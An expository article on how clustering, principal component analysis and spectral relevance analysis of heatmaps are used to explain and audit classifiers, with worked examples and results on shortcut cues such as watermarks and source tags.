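# Clustering, principal component analysis and trust scores as tools for explaining and auditing machine-learning models

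## What the three tools compute, and what they can be applied to

Researchers use clustering, principal component analysis (PCA) and nearest-neighbour trust scores to summarise what a trained machine-learning model does, or to decide which of its predictions to rely on. A clustering algorithm sorts data points into groups whose members lie close together. PCA finds the directions along which a set of points spreads out most. A trust score compares an input's distances to known examples of different classes. Statisticians developed the ideas behind all three for data in general, before modern neural networks existed. Each method takes a table of numbers, and whether the result is relevant to a model depends on where those numbers came from.

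### Classifiers and explanations of them

A classifier assigns each input to one of two or more classes. The input is a list of numbers, or features, such as the pixel values of an image or a patient's age and blood pressure. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) treats a trained model as a function f that turns this list into a score measuring the evidence for a class. When there are two classes, the classifier chooses between them based on whether the score exceeds a threshold. When there are more, it computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

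Neural classifiers usually convert their scores into positive numbers that add up to one, using a formula called softmax. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The number for the winning class is called the softmax confidence, and it need not match the probability that the class is correct. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, attached small extra predictors to intermediate layers of the language model Mistral 7B, so that the model could stop early whenever the softmax confidence passed a threshold. Even with the threshold at 0.95, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 11.3 to 15.6, because the predictors assigned high confidence to wrong answers. These predictors were only briefly trained, so the result is weak evidence about the confidence of a well-trained classifier.

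In a linear model the score is a weighted sum of the features, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so raising x₁ by one unit changes the score by w₁ whatever the other features are. In a non-linear model the effect of a feature depends on its own value or on the other features, as when a drug helps young patients and harms old ones. Deep neural networks are non-linear because each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs and passes every sum through a simple non-linear function. The numbers that the layers compute for a given input are called activations. One layer of a language model may produce several hundred activations for each word, and an analyst can treat that list as a data point.

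A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour produced after training, without changing the model. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) distinguishes global explanations, which describe what a model has learned overall, from local explanations, which describe why it made a particular prediction. Many local explanations take the form of an attribution, which is a list of each feature's numerical contribution to one prediction.

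Samek and colleagues explain a prediction by choosing a reference input near the one in question, approximating f there by a linear function, and crediting each feature with its slope multiplied by its distance from the reference value. They applied this method to a small neural network that had predicted low strength for a sample of concrete. Low cement content and below-average age counted towards that prediction, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag counted against it.

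For a linear model this recipe is exact. In a deep network the slopes can change erratically between almost identical inputs, which is one reason researchers have proposed dozens of other methods, including SHAP values. These methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, for instance about what the reference is or what it means for a feature to be absent. An analyst who clusters attributions relies on the same assumptions.

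Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, distinguish it from accuracy, how well the model performs its task, and from plausibility, how well the explanation agrees with expert knowledge. Suppose a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of a scan (the Clever Hans effect, success through an accidental cue). A heatmap that highlights this background is implausible but has high fidelity. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) cautions that a faithful explanation shows which features the model relies on but does not establish whether they belong to the phenomenon the model predicts.

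An explanation can also be faithful to the model on some inputs but not on others. An input is out of distribution when it differs systematically from those used to train the model or fit the explanation. Salfati replaced blocks of a language model (a block is the repeating unit of its layers) with linear approximations. Replacing the last block of Mistral 7B raised perplexity by 1.71, while replacing five blocks one after another raised it by 151. Errors accumulated, and each replacement also changed the numbers that reached the next block, so the later approximations received inputs unlike those Salfati had fitted them to.

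### Principal component analysis

PCA begins with a table of n data points and p features. The analyst subtracts each feature's mean and computes the covariance matrix S, a p × p table with the variance of each feature on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of features elsewhere. The task is then to find the direction, a vector **a** of length one, along which the points vary most. The variance along **a** is **a**ᵀS**a**. As Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, derive, the maximum satisfies

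S**a** = λ**a**,

which makes **a** an eigenvector of S, and the eigenvalue λ equals the variance along it. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component. The second is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to the first, and so on until there are p of them. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance of the data, so the variance explained by component j is λⱼ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues.

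Jolliffe and Cadima illustrate principal component analysis with nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first component explains 78.8% of the variance and amounts to overall size. The second explains 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, an aspect of shape. A two-dimensional plot of these components therefore keeps over 95% of the variance in the nine measurements. The reduction in dimensions can be much larger with images. In a sample of galaxy pictures with 4,096 pixels each, from the textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), 23 components explain 80% of the variance, though explaining 95% takes 356.

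How many components to keep is a matter of judgement. Jolliffe and Cadima describe keeping enough to account for 70% of the variance as a common but subjective cut-off. They also point out that changing a feature's units changes the components, because variance depends on units. The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation first.

### K-means and nearest neighbours

K-means is the most widely used clustering method. The analyst chooses a number k, and the algorithm looks for k centres that make the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre as small as possible:

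SSE = Σₓ min_c ‖x − c‖².

The standard algorithm starts from k provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until nothing changes. Neither step can increase the SSE, so the algorithm stops, though often at a local optimum. Different starting centres can give different clusters.

Schubert (2022), in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means*, observes that k-means always returns exactly k clusters, which falsely suggests success. The sum of squared errors (SSE) alone can't be used to choose k, because adding a centre can always reduce it until it reaches zero. Many analysts plot the SSE against k and look for an "elbow", a point after which adding centres reduces the SSE only slightly. Schubert drew such plots for several artificial data sets and found that they looked alike whether the data contained three clear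 clusters or none. Seven published rules for locating the elbow all gave at least four clusters for uniformly scattered points.

Schubert recommends comparing the fall in the SSE with the fall expected from data without clusters, or using an older measure such as the variance ratio criterion, which divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them, adjusting both for k. These methods still need care, since the variance ratio, applied mechanically, also splits uniform data. If an analysis finds that a model has "five types of behaviour", the number may therefore reflect the analyst's choice of k. Other algorithms define a group differently (spectral clustering, for example, uses a graph of similarities between points), but they also need a rule for how many groups to report.

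A nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from a given point to the closest point in a reference set, such as the training examples of a particular class. It depends on the distance measure and the features used to compute it.

### Describing the data and describing the model

None of these formulas contains a model. Suppose a bank trains two classifiers on the same loan applications, and one comes to rely on income and the other on postcode. PCA of the applications gives the same components in both cases, and k-means from the same starting centres gives the same clusters. These results describe the applicants and would be the same if the bank had trained no classifier.

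To learn about a classifier, the analyst has to apply the tool to something the classifier computes, such as its predictions, activations or attributions. In an audit, the analyst can still usefully start by clustering the raw applications, and then learn about the classifier by comparing its error rates across the clusters.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this requirement into a test. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones and checked whether the heatmaps meant to explain the predictions changed. Maps of plain gradients, the slopes of the score with respect to each pixel, did change. Maps from a variant called guided backpropagation stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers randomized. Some heatmaps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces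 outlines in a picture without using a model or training data.

Guided backpropagation failed the earlier test but passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used purpose-built tasks with several objects in each image. The later paper still keeps the principle that a method whose output is independent of the model cannot explain the model. PCA and clustering of raw inputs necessarily fail this test, because their calculations don't use the model's weights.

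PCA of activations can distinguish a trained model from an untrained one, though not equally well at every layer. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the variance explained by the first component in Pythia-160M, a small language model, and in three untrained copies with random weights, all given the same 88 articles.

| Where in the network | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
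| Embedding (before the first layer) | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 3 | 92.7% | 3.8–4.9% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

Training clearly produced the dominant component at layer 3, but at the embedding an analyst could hardly tell from the share of variance alone whether the model had been trained.

Structure found in a model's activations does not necessarily reflect what the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) studied sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many rarely active features. In many settings, the features scored about as well on standard interpretability measures when the language model had random weights as when it was trained. Much of the structure in activations can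 come from the text itself, which even a random network passes along. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with those from a randomised model, and the same precaution makes sense for PCA and clustering.

### A linear classifier that ignores 90% of the variance

A component may also hold most of the variance and have no influence on the decision. Take two features with mean zero and covariance matrix

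S = [[5, 4], [4, 5]].

The eigenvalues solve (5 − λ)² − 16 = 0, so they are 9 and 1. The first component points along (1, 1), the direction in which both features rise together, and explains 9/10 of the variance. The second points along (1, −1) and explains the remaining 1/10.

A simple linear classifier that outputs "A" when x₁ − x₂ is positive and "B" when it is negative depends only on the second component. It assigns (4, 3) to A and (3, 4) to B, but both points project to (3.5, 3.5) on the first component. An analyst who keeps "90% of the variance" therefore discards everything the classifier uses. K-means with k = 2 also fails to separate A from B if the points follow a normal distribution, because it cuts the elongated cloud across its long axis and each cluster ends up half A and half B.

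The 90% also depends on the units of the features. If someone records x₁ in millimetres instead of centimetres and adjusts the classifier's weight to match, every prediction stays the same, but the first component explains 99.6% of the variance and points almost entirely along x₁.

Applying PCA to attributions instead of inputs does not automatically solve the problem. The attribution for the score x₁ − x₂, with zero as the reference, is the pair (x₁, −x₂). The covariance matrix of these pairs is [[5, −4], [−4, 5]], whose eigenvalues are again 9 and 1. The first component still tracks x₁ + x₂, so it captures large contributions that cancel each other out in the score.

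Statisticians have long known that PCA can discard information needed for prediction, because it maximises variance without considering labels or the costs of errors. *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression* (Jolliffe, 1982) uses four examples to counter the belief that components with small eigenvalues are rarely useful for prediction. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (Tembine, 2026) constructs an extreme case in which PCA keeps over 99.9999% of the variance but loses all information about a rare class, so the best possible classifier on the reduced data gives the same answer for every input.

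In the trained language model GPT-2, the directions in which activations vary most are mostly not the ones that matter. Salfati projected the activations of the model's middle blocks onto their leading components and measured perplexity, which was 47 for the intact model. Keeping 8 of 768 dimensions, which held about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity to 3,441. Keeping 256 dimensions, which held about 99.9%, still raised it to 145. According to Salfati, a direction's importance is its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it, and PCA measures only the variance.

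*Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) tested the effect of small pushes to GPT-2's activations along chosen directions. Pushes along the eight directions of greatest variance shifted the output distribution by 0.12, compared with 0.56 for random directions. Salfati, using weaker noise and a different measure, found roughly equal sensitivity in all directions. The two results disagree on whether high-variance directions matter less than others per unit of push, but neither suggests that they matter more.

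Eigen CAM, a heatmap method for image models, computes the principal components of a network's activations. Lago and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration tested it on a lesion detector, using 150 synthetic mammograms with known lesion locations. Eigen CAM had lower fidelity than Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the network and records the effect on the prediction. Masking the region that Eigen CAM highlighted left the detector's accuracy largely intact.

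### XOR: when no single direction is enough

In the covariance example, an analyst who looked at the second component would have found the decisive direction. Non-linear models can work without such a direction. The exclusive-or (XOR) problem illustrates this. Each corner of a square, (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), is labelled "same" if its coordinates have equal signs and "different" otherwise.

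Both features have variance 1 and their covariance is 0, so the two eigenvalues are equal, each component explains 50% of the variance, and any direction can serve as the first component. No direction allows a single threshold to separate the "same" corners from the "different" ones. On every line through the centre, the two "same" corners project to opposite values, t and −t, and the two "different" corners project to u and −u. A threshold with both "same" corners above it must be zero or negative, but a threshold with both "different" corners below it must be positive.

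With k = 2, k-means puts adjacent corners in the same cluster. Pairing the top two corners and the bottom two gives an SSE of 4. Grouping the corners by label pairs them diagonally, which places both centres in the middle of the square and gives an SSE of 8. Separating one corner from the other three gives about 5.3. The best solution therefore puts one corner of each label in each cluster. With k = 4, every corner has its own cluster and the SSE is zero, but the result doesn't show which clusters share a label.

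The model f(x) = x₁x₂ solves the problem exactly, with output 1 for "same" and −1 for "different". Its attributions look quite different from its inputs. Integrated gradients, a method that Samek and colleagues review, averages the slope of the model's output with respect to each feature along the straight path from a reference to the input, then multiplies each average by the change in that feature. The table uses the centre of the square as the reference and lists the attributions for f and for a second model, g(x) = x₁, which has learned only to separate right from left.

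| Corner | Label | Attribution for f = x₁x₂ | Attribution for g = x₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | same | (½, ½) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | same | (½, ½) | (−1, 0) |
| (1, −1) | different | (−½, −½) | (1, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | different | (−½, −½) | (−1, 0) |

K-means with k = 2 on the attributions for f recovers the two labels exactly, and a single principal component explains all the variance in those attributions. On the attributions for g, k-means separates the right corners from the left. The inputs are the same four corners in both cases, so the difference in clusters comes from the models.

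The result also depends on the attribution method. The simpler method of multiplying slope by distance, with the same reference, gives (0, 0) for f at every corner, because both slopes of x₁x₂ are zero at the centre of the square. K-means then cannot separate the corners, since their attributions are identical.

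## Clustering heatmaps to find what an image classifier relies on

Clustering attributions worked in the XOR example, which had only two features and four inputs. An image classifier takes thousands of pixels as features, and it may use different evidence for different pictures of the same kind of object. Researchers have therefore clustered such classifiers' heatmaps and looked at each cluster for evidence that the classifier should not be using.

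### The Clever Hans effect

A trained model can reach right answers through an accidental cue. This is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin who became a sensation in the early 1900s because he seemed to do arithmetic. In 1907 it emerged that he was reading his questioner's body language. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) recount the story in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*.

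Ordinary testing tends to miss a classifier's reliance on spurious cues because developers usually split one collection of images into training and test sets, so a cue that works in the first also works in the second. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays using hospital-specific markers, which correlated with how common pneumonia was among each hospital's patients. Such a network can score well on held-out images from the same hospitals and fail on images from others.

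Looking for unusual activations does not solve the problem either, as an experiment by Anders and colleagues shows. They made two versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, by adding a small grey patch to some of the pictures. In the first version, the patch appeared on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures, as an accidental cue might. In the second, they imitated a deliberate attack (a "backdoor") by adding the patch to 10% of all pictures and relabelling those as aeroplanes. They trained a network on each version, took its activations for every picture labelled "aeroplane", and scored each picture by its distance from the average along the first principal component.

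This score separated the relabelled pictures from the real aeroplanes perfectly, but it did barely better than chance on the accidental cue. Only the patch connects a relabelled frog with aeroplanes, so the network has to respond strongly to the patch. On a real aeroplane, the patch appears beside wings and sky, and the network can use all of them. The activations then contain no obvious outliers, even if the patch affects the prediction.

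### Dividing a prediction among the pixels

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method that clusters heatmaps. The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a classifier's score for a class among the pixels of the image.

LRP works backwards from the score. Each neuron holds some share of the score, its relevance, and hands it down to the neurons in the layer below in proportion to what they contributed:

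Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of lower-layer neuron i to neuron j, typically i's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. The sum over k includes all lower-layer neurons that feed into j.

For example, a network with two input pixels and two hidden neurons might produce a score of 6, with the first neuron contributing 4 and the second 2. If the pixels contributed 3 and 1 to the first neuron, they receive 3 and 1 of its relevance. If they contributed equally to the second, they receive 1 each from it. The first pixel's total relevance is then 3 + 1 = 4 and the second's is 1 + 1 = 2, which add up to the score of 6. A pixel can also receive negative relevance, which counts as evidence against the class.

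The rule has several variants, which differ, for example, in how they treat negative contributions. Analysts often use different variants for different types of layer. All of them aim to divide the score among the pixels, whereas a gradient map shows how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with gradient maps on a network that played the video game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. LRP marked the ball, while the gradient was strongest in the area around it, where a ball would have changed the score most.

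### From heatmaps to clusters

SpRAy first shrinks the heatmaps for all images of one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues laid a grid of 20 × 20 cells over each heatmap and added up the relevance in each cell, which reduced each heatmap to 400 numbers. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave qualitatively the same results. Shrinking the heatmaps saves computing time and makes two of them count as similar when their relevance falls in roughly the same place.

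The next step is a graph in which every heatmap is a point and links join similar heatmaps. Delzer and Bender describe a common measure of similarity, the Gaussian kernel:

sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²),

where hᵢ and hⱼ are two heatmaps written as lists of numbers. Identical heatmaps have similarity 1, and the value falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The analyst chooses σ, which sets how fast it falls, and usually keeps only the links from each heatmap to its nearest neighbours. The 2019 analysis used a simpler graph, with a link of strength 1 wherever one heatmap was among the nearest neighbours of the other and no link elsewhere.

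Spectral clustering then looks for parts of the graph with many links inside and few links between them. It puts the similarities into a matrix S, and the total similarity of each heatmap to all the others on the diagonal of a second matrix D. The graph Laplacian is

L = D − S.

Its smallest eigenvalue is always zero. If the graph falls into several pieces with no links between them, there is one zero eigenvalue for each piece. Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly, and a few weak links turn the additional zeros into small positive numbers. The analyst therefore lists the eigenvalues from the smallest upwards and looks for a sudden jump, the eigengap. The number of eigenvalues before the jump suggests the number of clusters. (In practice both groups of researchers used a normalised version of L, which makes classes of different sizes easier to compare.)

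An example with four heatmaps shows this. The first two have similarity 1, as do the last two. The second and third have similarity 0.1, and all other pairs have similarity 0. The eigenvalues of L are 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105, and the jump after the second suggests two clusters. The eigenvector for 0.095 is proportional to (1, 0.905, −0.905, −1). It has one entry per heatmap, and the signs separate the first pair from the second.

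With real data, the analyst takes the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues come before the gap, uses each heatmap's entries in them as its new coordinates, and runs an ordinary clustering algorithm such as k-means on those coordinates. This helps when clusters are long or curved, because a chain of links can connect two heatmaps that lie far apart. The 2019 paper gives no reason for using spectral clustering, but Delzer and Bender suggest this as a likely one.

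An eigengap can come after the first eigenvalue, so the method, unlike k-means, can indicate that there is only one cluster. But the gap is clear only when the clusters are distinct. Lapuschkin and colleagues drew points from four normal distributions with centres two units apart. With a standard deviation of 0.2 there were four zero eigenvalues, and with 0.4 there was still a clear gap after the fourth eigenvalue. With 0.8 the distributions overlapped so much that no distinct gap remained.

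In the last step, a person looks at the images and heatmaps in each cluster and decides what they have in common. Analysts often use t-SNE or UMAP for this, two algorithms that place similar items close together on a flat map. SpRAy doesn't identify objects such as horses or watermarks, so interpreting a cluster is left entirely to the person.

### Horses and aeroplanes

SpRAy's best-known results concern PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers, both long since replaced by newer designs. One was a deep neural network first trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises small patterns of light and dark in several regions of the picture and applies a linear classifier to the summaries. The two did about equally well on horses. Average precision,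 a measure of how well a classifier ranks true examples above others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

In the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on horses and riders, while much of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance in some pictures lay on a small line of text in the lower left corner naming the source. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing this tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The tagged pictures all came from the same online collection of horse photographs.

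SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps into four groups. In one, the relevance fell on a horse and rider, and in another, on hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. In the remaining two groups, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones, it fell on the source tag. The tag produced two groups because its position changes with the shape of the picture and SpRAy compares heatmaps by position.

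When the same procedure was applied to the photographs themselves, the largest gap instead came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates one connected group. The clusters followed the layout and colours of the scene. The neural network's heatmaps also formed one group. The separate tag clusters therefore come from the Fisher vector classifier and its heatmaps.

To check that the tag affected the predictions, the researchers edited some pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture that the Fisher vector classifier had recognised, the classifier no longer labelled it a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier's answer changed to "horse". Removing the tag barely changed the neural network's prediction. These edits are stronger evidence than the clusters because they show directly that the Fisher vector classifier's answer depends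 on the tag.

The heatmaps indicated that the Fisher vector classifier relied on hurdles to recognise horses and the neural network did not. Success rates alone would not have revealed this difference, because both classifiers seemed to recognise horses more easily when a hurdle was in the picture. The neural network's heatmaps marked the horse and the rider's knees as relevant, and the pictures with hurdles happened to show horses from the front in mid-jump.

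The researchers already knew about the source tag from individual heatmaps, so the horse result mainly confirmed that SpRAy could recover a known problem. SpRAy also revealed a problem with the aeroplanes that nobody had noticed when inspecting the heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. The neural network needed square inputs, so the developers had extended each picture to a square by repeating the pixels at its edge. For many aeroplanes, this produced plain blue strips above and below the photograph. A small cluster of heatmaps had strong relevance on these strips.

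Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this explanation by making the pictures square in other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the network's score for "aeroplane" on real aeroplane pictures. Strips of random noise lowered it most, and strips of sky blue lowered it less than cropping did. On pictures without aeroplanes, strips of a suitable plain colour raised the score. The effect was larger with strips above and below the picture than with strips at the sides, which makes sense for photographs taken looking up at the sky. Still, most of the network's relevance for aeroplanes lay on the aeroplanes, so the strips consistently influenced its predictions but weren't their main basis.

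*Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) later applied the method to networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Brains differ in shape, so the researchers first warped every heatmap to a standard brain so that the same position corresponded to the same anatomical region in each one.

Neither the eigengap nor the clustering is a statistical test. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) makes this criticism and instead proposes dividing images into blocks, ranking the blocks by their importance to the model, and using permutation tests to compare the rankings of several models. SpRAy only produces candidates, which an analyst still has to test with experiments like those with the tag and the strips.

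### Ranking a thousand classes

Reading eigenvalues by hand is practical for 20 classes, but ImageNet has 1,000, so Anders and colleagues automated part of the search. They clustered each class's heatmaps in several ways and measured how well the clusters separated by comparing the spread between clusters with the spread within them. They then averaged these measurements across the clusterings to get one separability score per class. An analyst can start with the highest-scoring classes.

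The class "laptop" ranked first because it had a large cluster of almost identical product pictures. "Garbage truck" had a cluster of images with the same watermark. In "stole" (a kind of shawl), one cluster showed mannequins, with much of the relevance on the mannequin's head. "Carton" had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters and one in Latin letters.

To test the ranking, the researchers inspected the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones. Among the top 20, the score was a good guide to which classes contained a suspicious cue. In the other two samples it did about as well as guessing, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained suspicious cues. A high score is therefore a reason to inspect a class, but a class with a low score may still contain a suspicious cue. The researchers decided what counted as suspicious, which makes the check less objective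 than one with a planted cue.

They also tested the method on handwritten digits with a planted colour cue. For each digit from 0 to 9, they coloured a fifth of its images, trained a separate network, and tested it on images that were all in the chosen colour. For five digits, the separability score was high and accuracy on the coloured images fell below 30%, so the clusters correctly identified networks that had learned to rely on the colour. The method missed this problem for the digit 8, where the network often classified coloured images as 8 but the score was close to zero. The digit 1 had a high score even though its network was comparatively hard to confuse.

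A cluster can also be well separated without being suspicious. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the score contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third showed bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks but which the classifier should not use to identify them. An automatic rule that flagged only the most distinct cluster would have picked the wrong one.

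### A test with planted cues

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on a harder task, labelling each training image by whether it contains the misleading cue (the confounder). Several methods for correcting a model need these labels, which rarely exist, and SpRAy is one of the few alternatives to labelling every image by hand. The study measured how many of SpRAy's labels were right and how well the corrected models performed.

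| Dataset | What the classifier should decide | Misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | whether a small square is dark or bright | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | whether a person is smiling | opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | whether a person is blond | gender |
| Camelyon17 | whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases | colour cast, which depends on the hospital |
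| Follicles | whether an ovarian follicle is at an early or a growing stage | size of the follicle |

Follicles already contained a natural correlation, and the researchers left it unchanged. They built two variants of each of the other datasets, for nine datasets in all, including Follicles. In the symmetric variant of CelebA Smiling, for example, 98% of the smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the others had a faint one. In the asymmetric variants, the cue was split evenly in one class and 98 to 2 in the other. Each of the eight variants had 800 training images and 200 validation images. Each minority group, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, had only 8 of the training images and 2 of the validation images.

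The classifiers, which all used a standard design called ResNet-18, readily learned the cues. On symmetric Squares, the classifier was right on 97.5% of the validation images, where cue and class were still correlated. Accuracy dropped to 51.1% on test images in which all four combinations of class and cue were equally common, and was 1.8% for the worst combination.

SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine variants: both versions of Squares, symmetric CelebA Smiling, asymmetric Camelyon17, and Follicles. It failed on both versions of CelebA Blond and on asymmetric CelebA Smiling. On symmetric Camelyon17 it gave labels for the cancerous tissue but not for the healthy tissue, so the researchers dropped that variant too.

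Some of the successes were only partial. Nearly all labels were correct on Squares, but on CelebA Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 non-smiling faces to the group with bold watermarks, and only 6 belonged there. The group actually contained 10 images. An analyst who trusted these labels would have mistaken 24 ordinary images for examples of the rare combination.

The results also depended on much human work. Delzer and Bender tried heatmaps from different layers of the network, different numbers of eigenvectors, and several ways of preparing the data. An intermediate layer worked best for Squares, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers. They then ran four clustering algorithms, including k-means, on the eigenvector coordinates. The algorithms almost never gave usable labels, possibly because the groups differed so much in size, so they drew the clusters by hand on t-SNE and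 UMAP maps.

They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't know it could have repeated all of the successes. Without that knowledge, it is hard to tell when to stop tuning. For instance, UMAP tended to split the majority group into several pieces, which a newcomer could easily mistake for separate strategies.

In another respect, the test was harder than the one from 2019, because the rare combinations made up 2% of a class, whereas the source tag had appeared in about 20% of horse pictures. But rarity doesn't fully explain SpRAy's errors. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the healthy tissue consisted of 250 images from each of the two hospitals, yet SpRAy's labels for it were only 71% and 65% correct. Random labels would have been about 50% correct.

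### Correcting a model with cluster labels

The researchers used the labels in several correction methods. One of them, RR-ClArC, first finds a direction in the network's activations that distinguishes images with the cue from images without it. Errors in the labels may make this direction wrong. RR-ClArC then trains the network further, adding a penalty when the output is sensitive to movement along the direction.

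The table shows average group accuracy, the mean of the accuracies in the four combinations of class and cue. The second column gives the share of correct SpRAy labels in the group where that share was lowest.

| Variant | Correct labels, worst group | Before correction | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 81.8% | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 98.4% | 68.1 | 92.4 | 90.4 |
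| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 20.0% | 51.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 64.5% | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Follicles | 63.4% | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 |

On CelebA Smiling and Follicles, the SpRAy labels gave results about 11 points worse than the true labels, and on Follicles the "corrected" network was worse than the original. Wrong labels may not fully explain these losses. On Symmetric Squares, the SpRAy labels gave a result 7 points better than the true ones even though the two sets were almost identical, so something other than label errors must have caused that difference.

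Delzer and Bender trace much of the erratic behaviour to how they chose the final model. RR-ClArC has many settings, and small adjustments can change the result drastically. They tried many combinations and kept the one with the best average group accuracy on the validation images. With two validation images in a minority group, the accuracy for that group can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a poor model can classify both images correctly by luck.

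Wrong labels make this worse, because the two images may not belong to the group. On CelebA Smiling, one of the 20 candidates that scored best on the validation images would have done about as well on the test images as the best model with true labels. The noisy labels were therefore good enough to produce a successful correction, but the researchers chose a different model based on the validation images.

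This explanation fits Follicles less well, because its validation set contained more than two images per group. With SpRAy labels on that dataset, a candidate's validation score gave almost no indication of its test score. The researchers think SpRAy may have picked up some other cue, although on inspection the clusters seemed to differ roughly by follicle size. They could not check this without labels for the other cue.

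A simpler correction method, P-ClArC, removes the cue's direction from the activations instead of penalising it. With the same SpRAy labels, it improved on the uncorrected network in all five cases. On Follicles it reached 78.3, compared with 76.6 for true labels. Labels of this quality can still be useful, but five variants with one reported result each are too few to estimate how much a given amount of label noise reduces accuracy.

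The most consistent method in the study, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), did not use cluster labels. It generates altered versions of the training images that change the classifier's answer, and an expert judges whether the correct answer has changed too. If making a watermark bolder changes the classifier's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the expert rejects the change, and the altered image joins the training data with its original label. CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine variants when the label-based methods used true labels. In the experiments, a second network trained on balanced data acted as the expert. A real user would need a person who knows enough to judge the images, and considerably more computing time.

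### Why a tag is easier to find than gender

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it works best when a cue produces relevance in the same place every time. Suppose every heatmap has a total relevance of 1. Two pictures with a source tag each have 0.8 in the corner cell and 0.2 in a different other cell. The squared distance between them is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A third picture, without a tag, has all its relevance in one cell on the horse, where the other two have none. Its squared distance from either tagged picture is 0.8² + 0.2² + 1² = 1.68. With σ² = ½, the Gaussian kernel gives the two tagged pictures a similarity of 0.92, but a tagged and an untagged picture only 0.19, so the tagged pictures form an obvious cluster.

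Suppose a classifier uses gender to decide whether someone is blond. Gender has no single location in a photograph. As Delzer and Bender point out, a network has to infer it from features such as beard, hairstyle, chin, eyebrows and makeup. One heatmap may have 0.8 on a beard and another 0.8 on the eyebrows, with the remaining 0.2 of each in a separate cell. Their squared distance is 0.8² + 0.8² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 1.36, and their similarity is 0.26. Although the classifier relies on gender in both pictures, this is only slightly higher than the similarity of 0.19 between either heatmap and one for a picture where it does not use gender.

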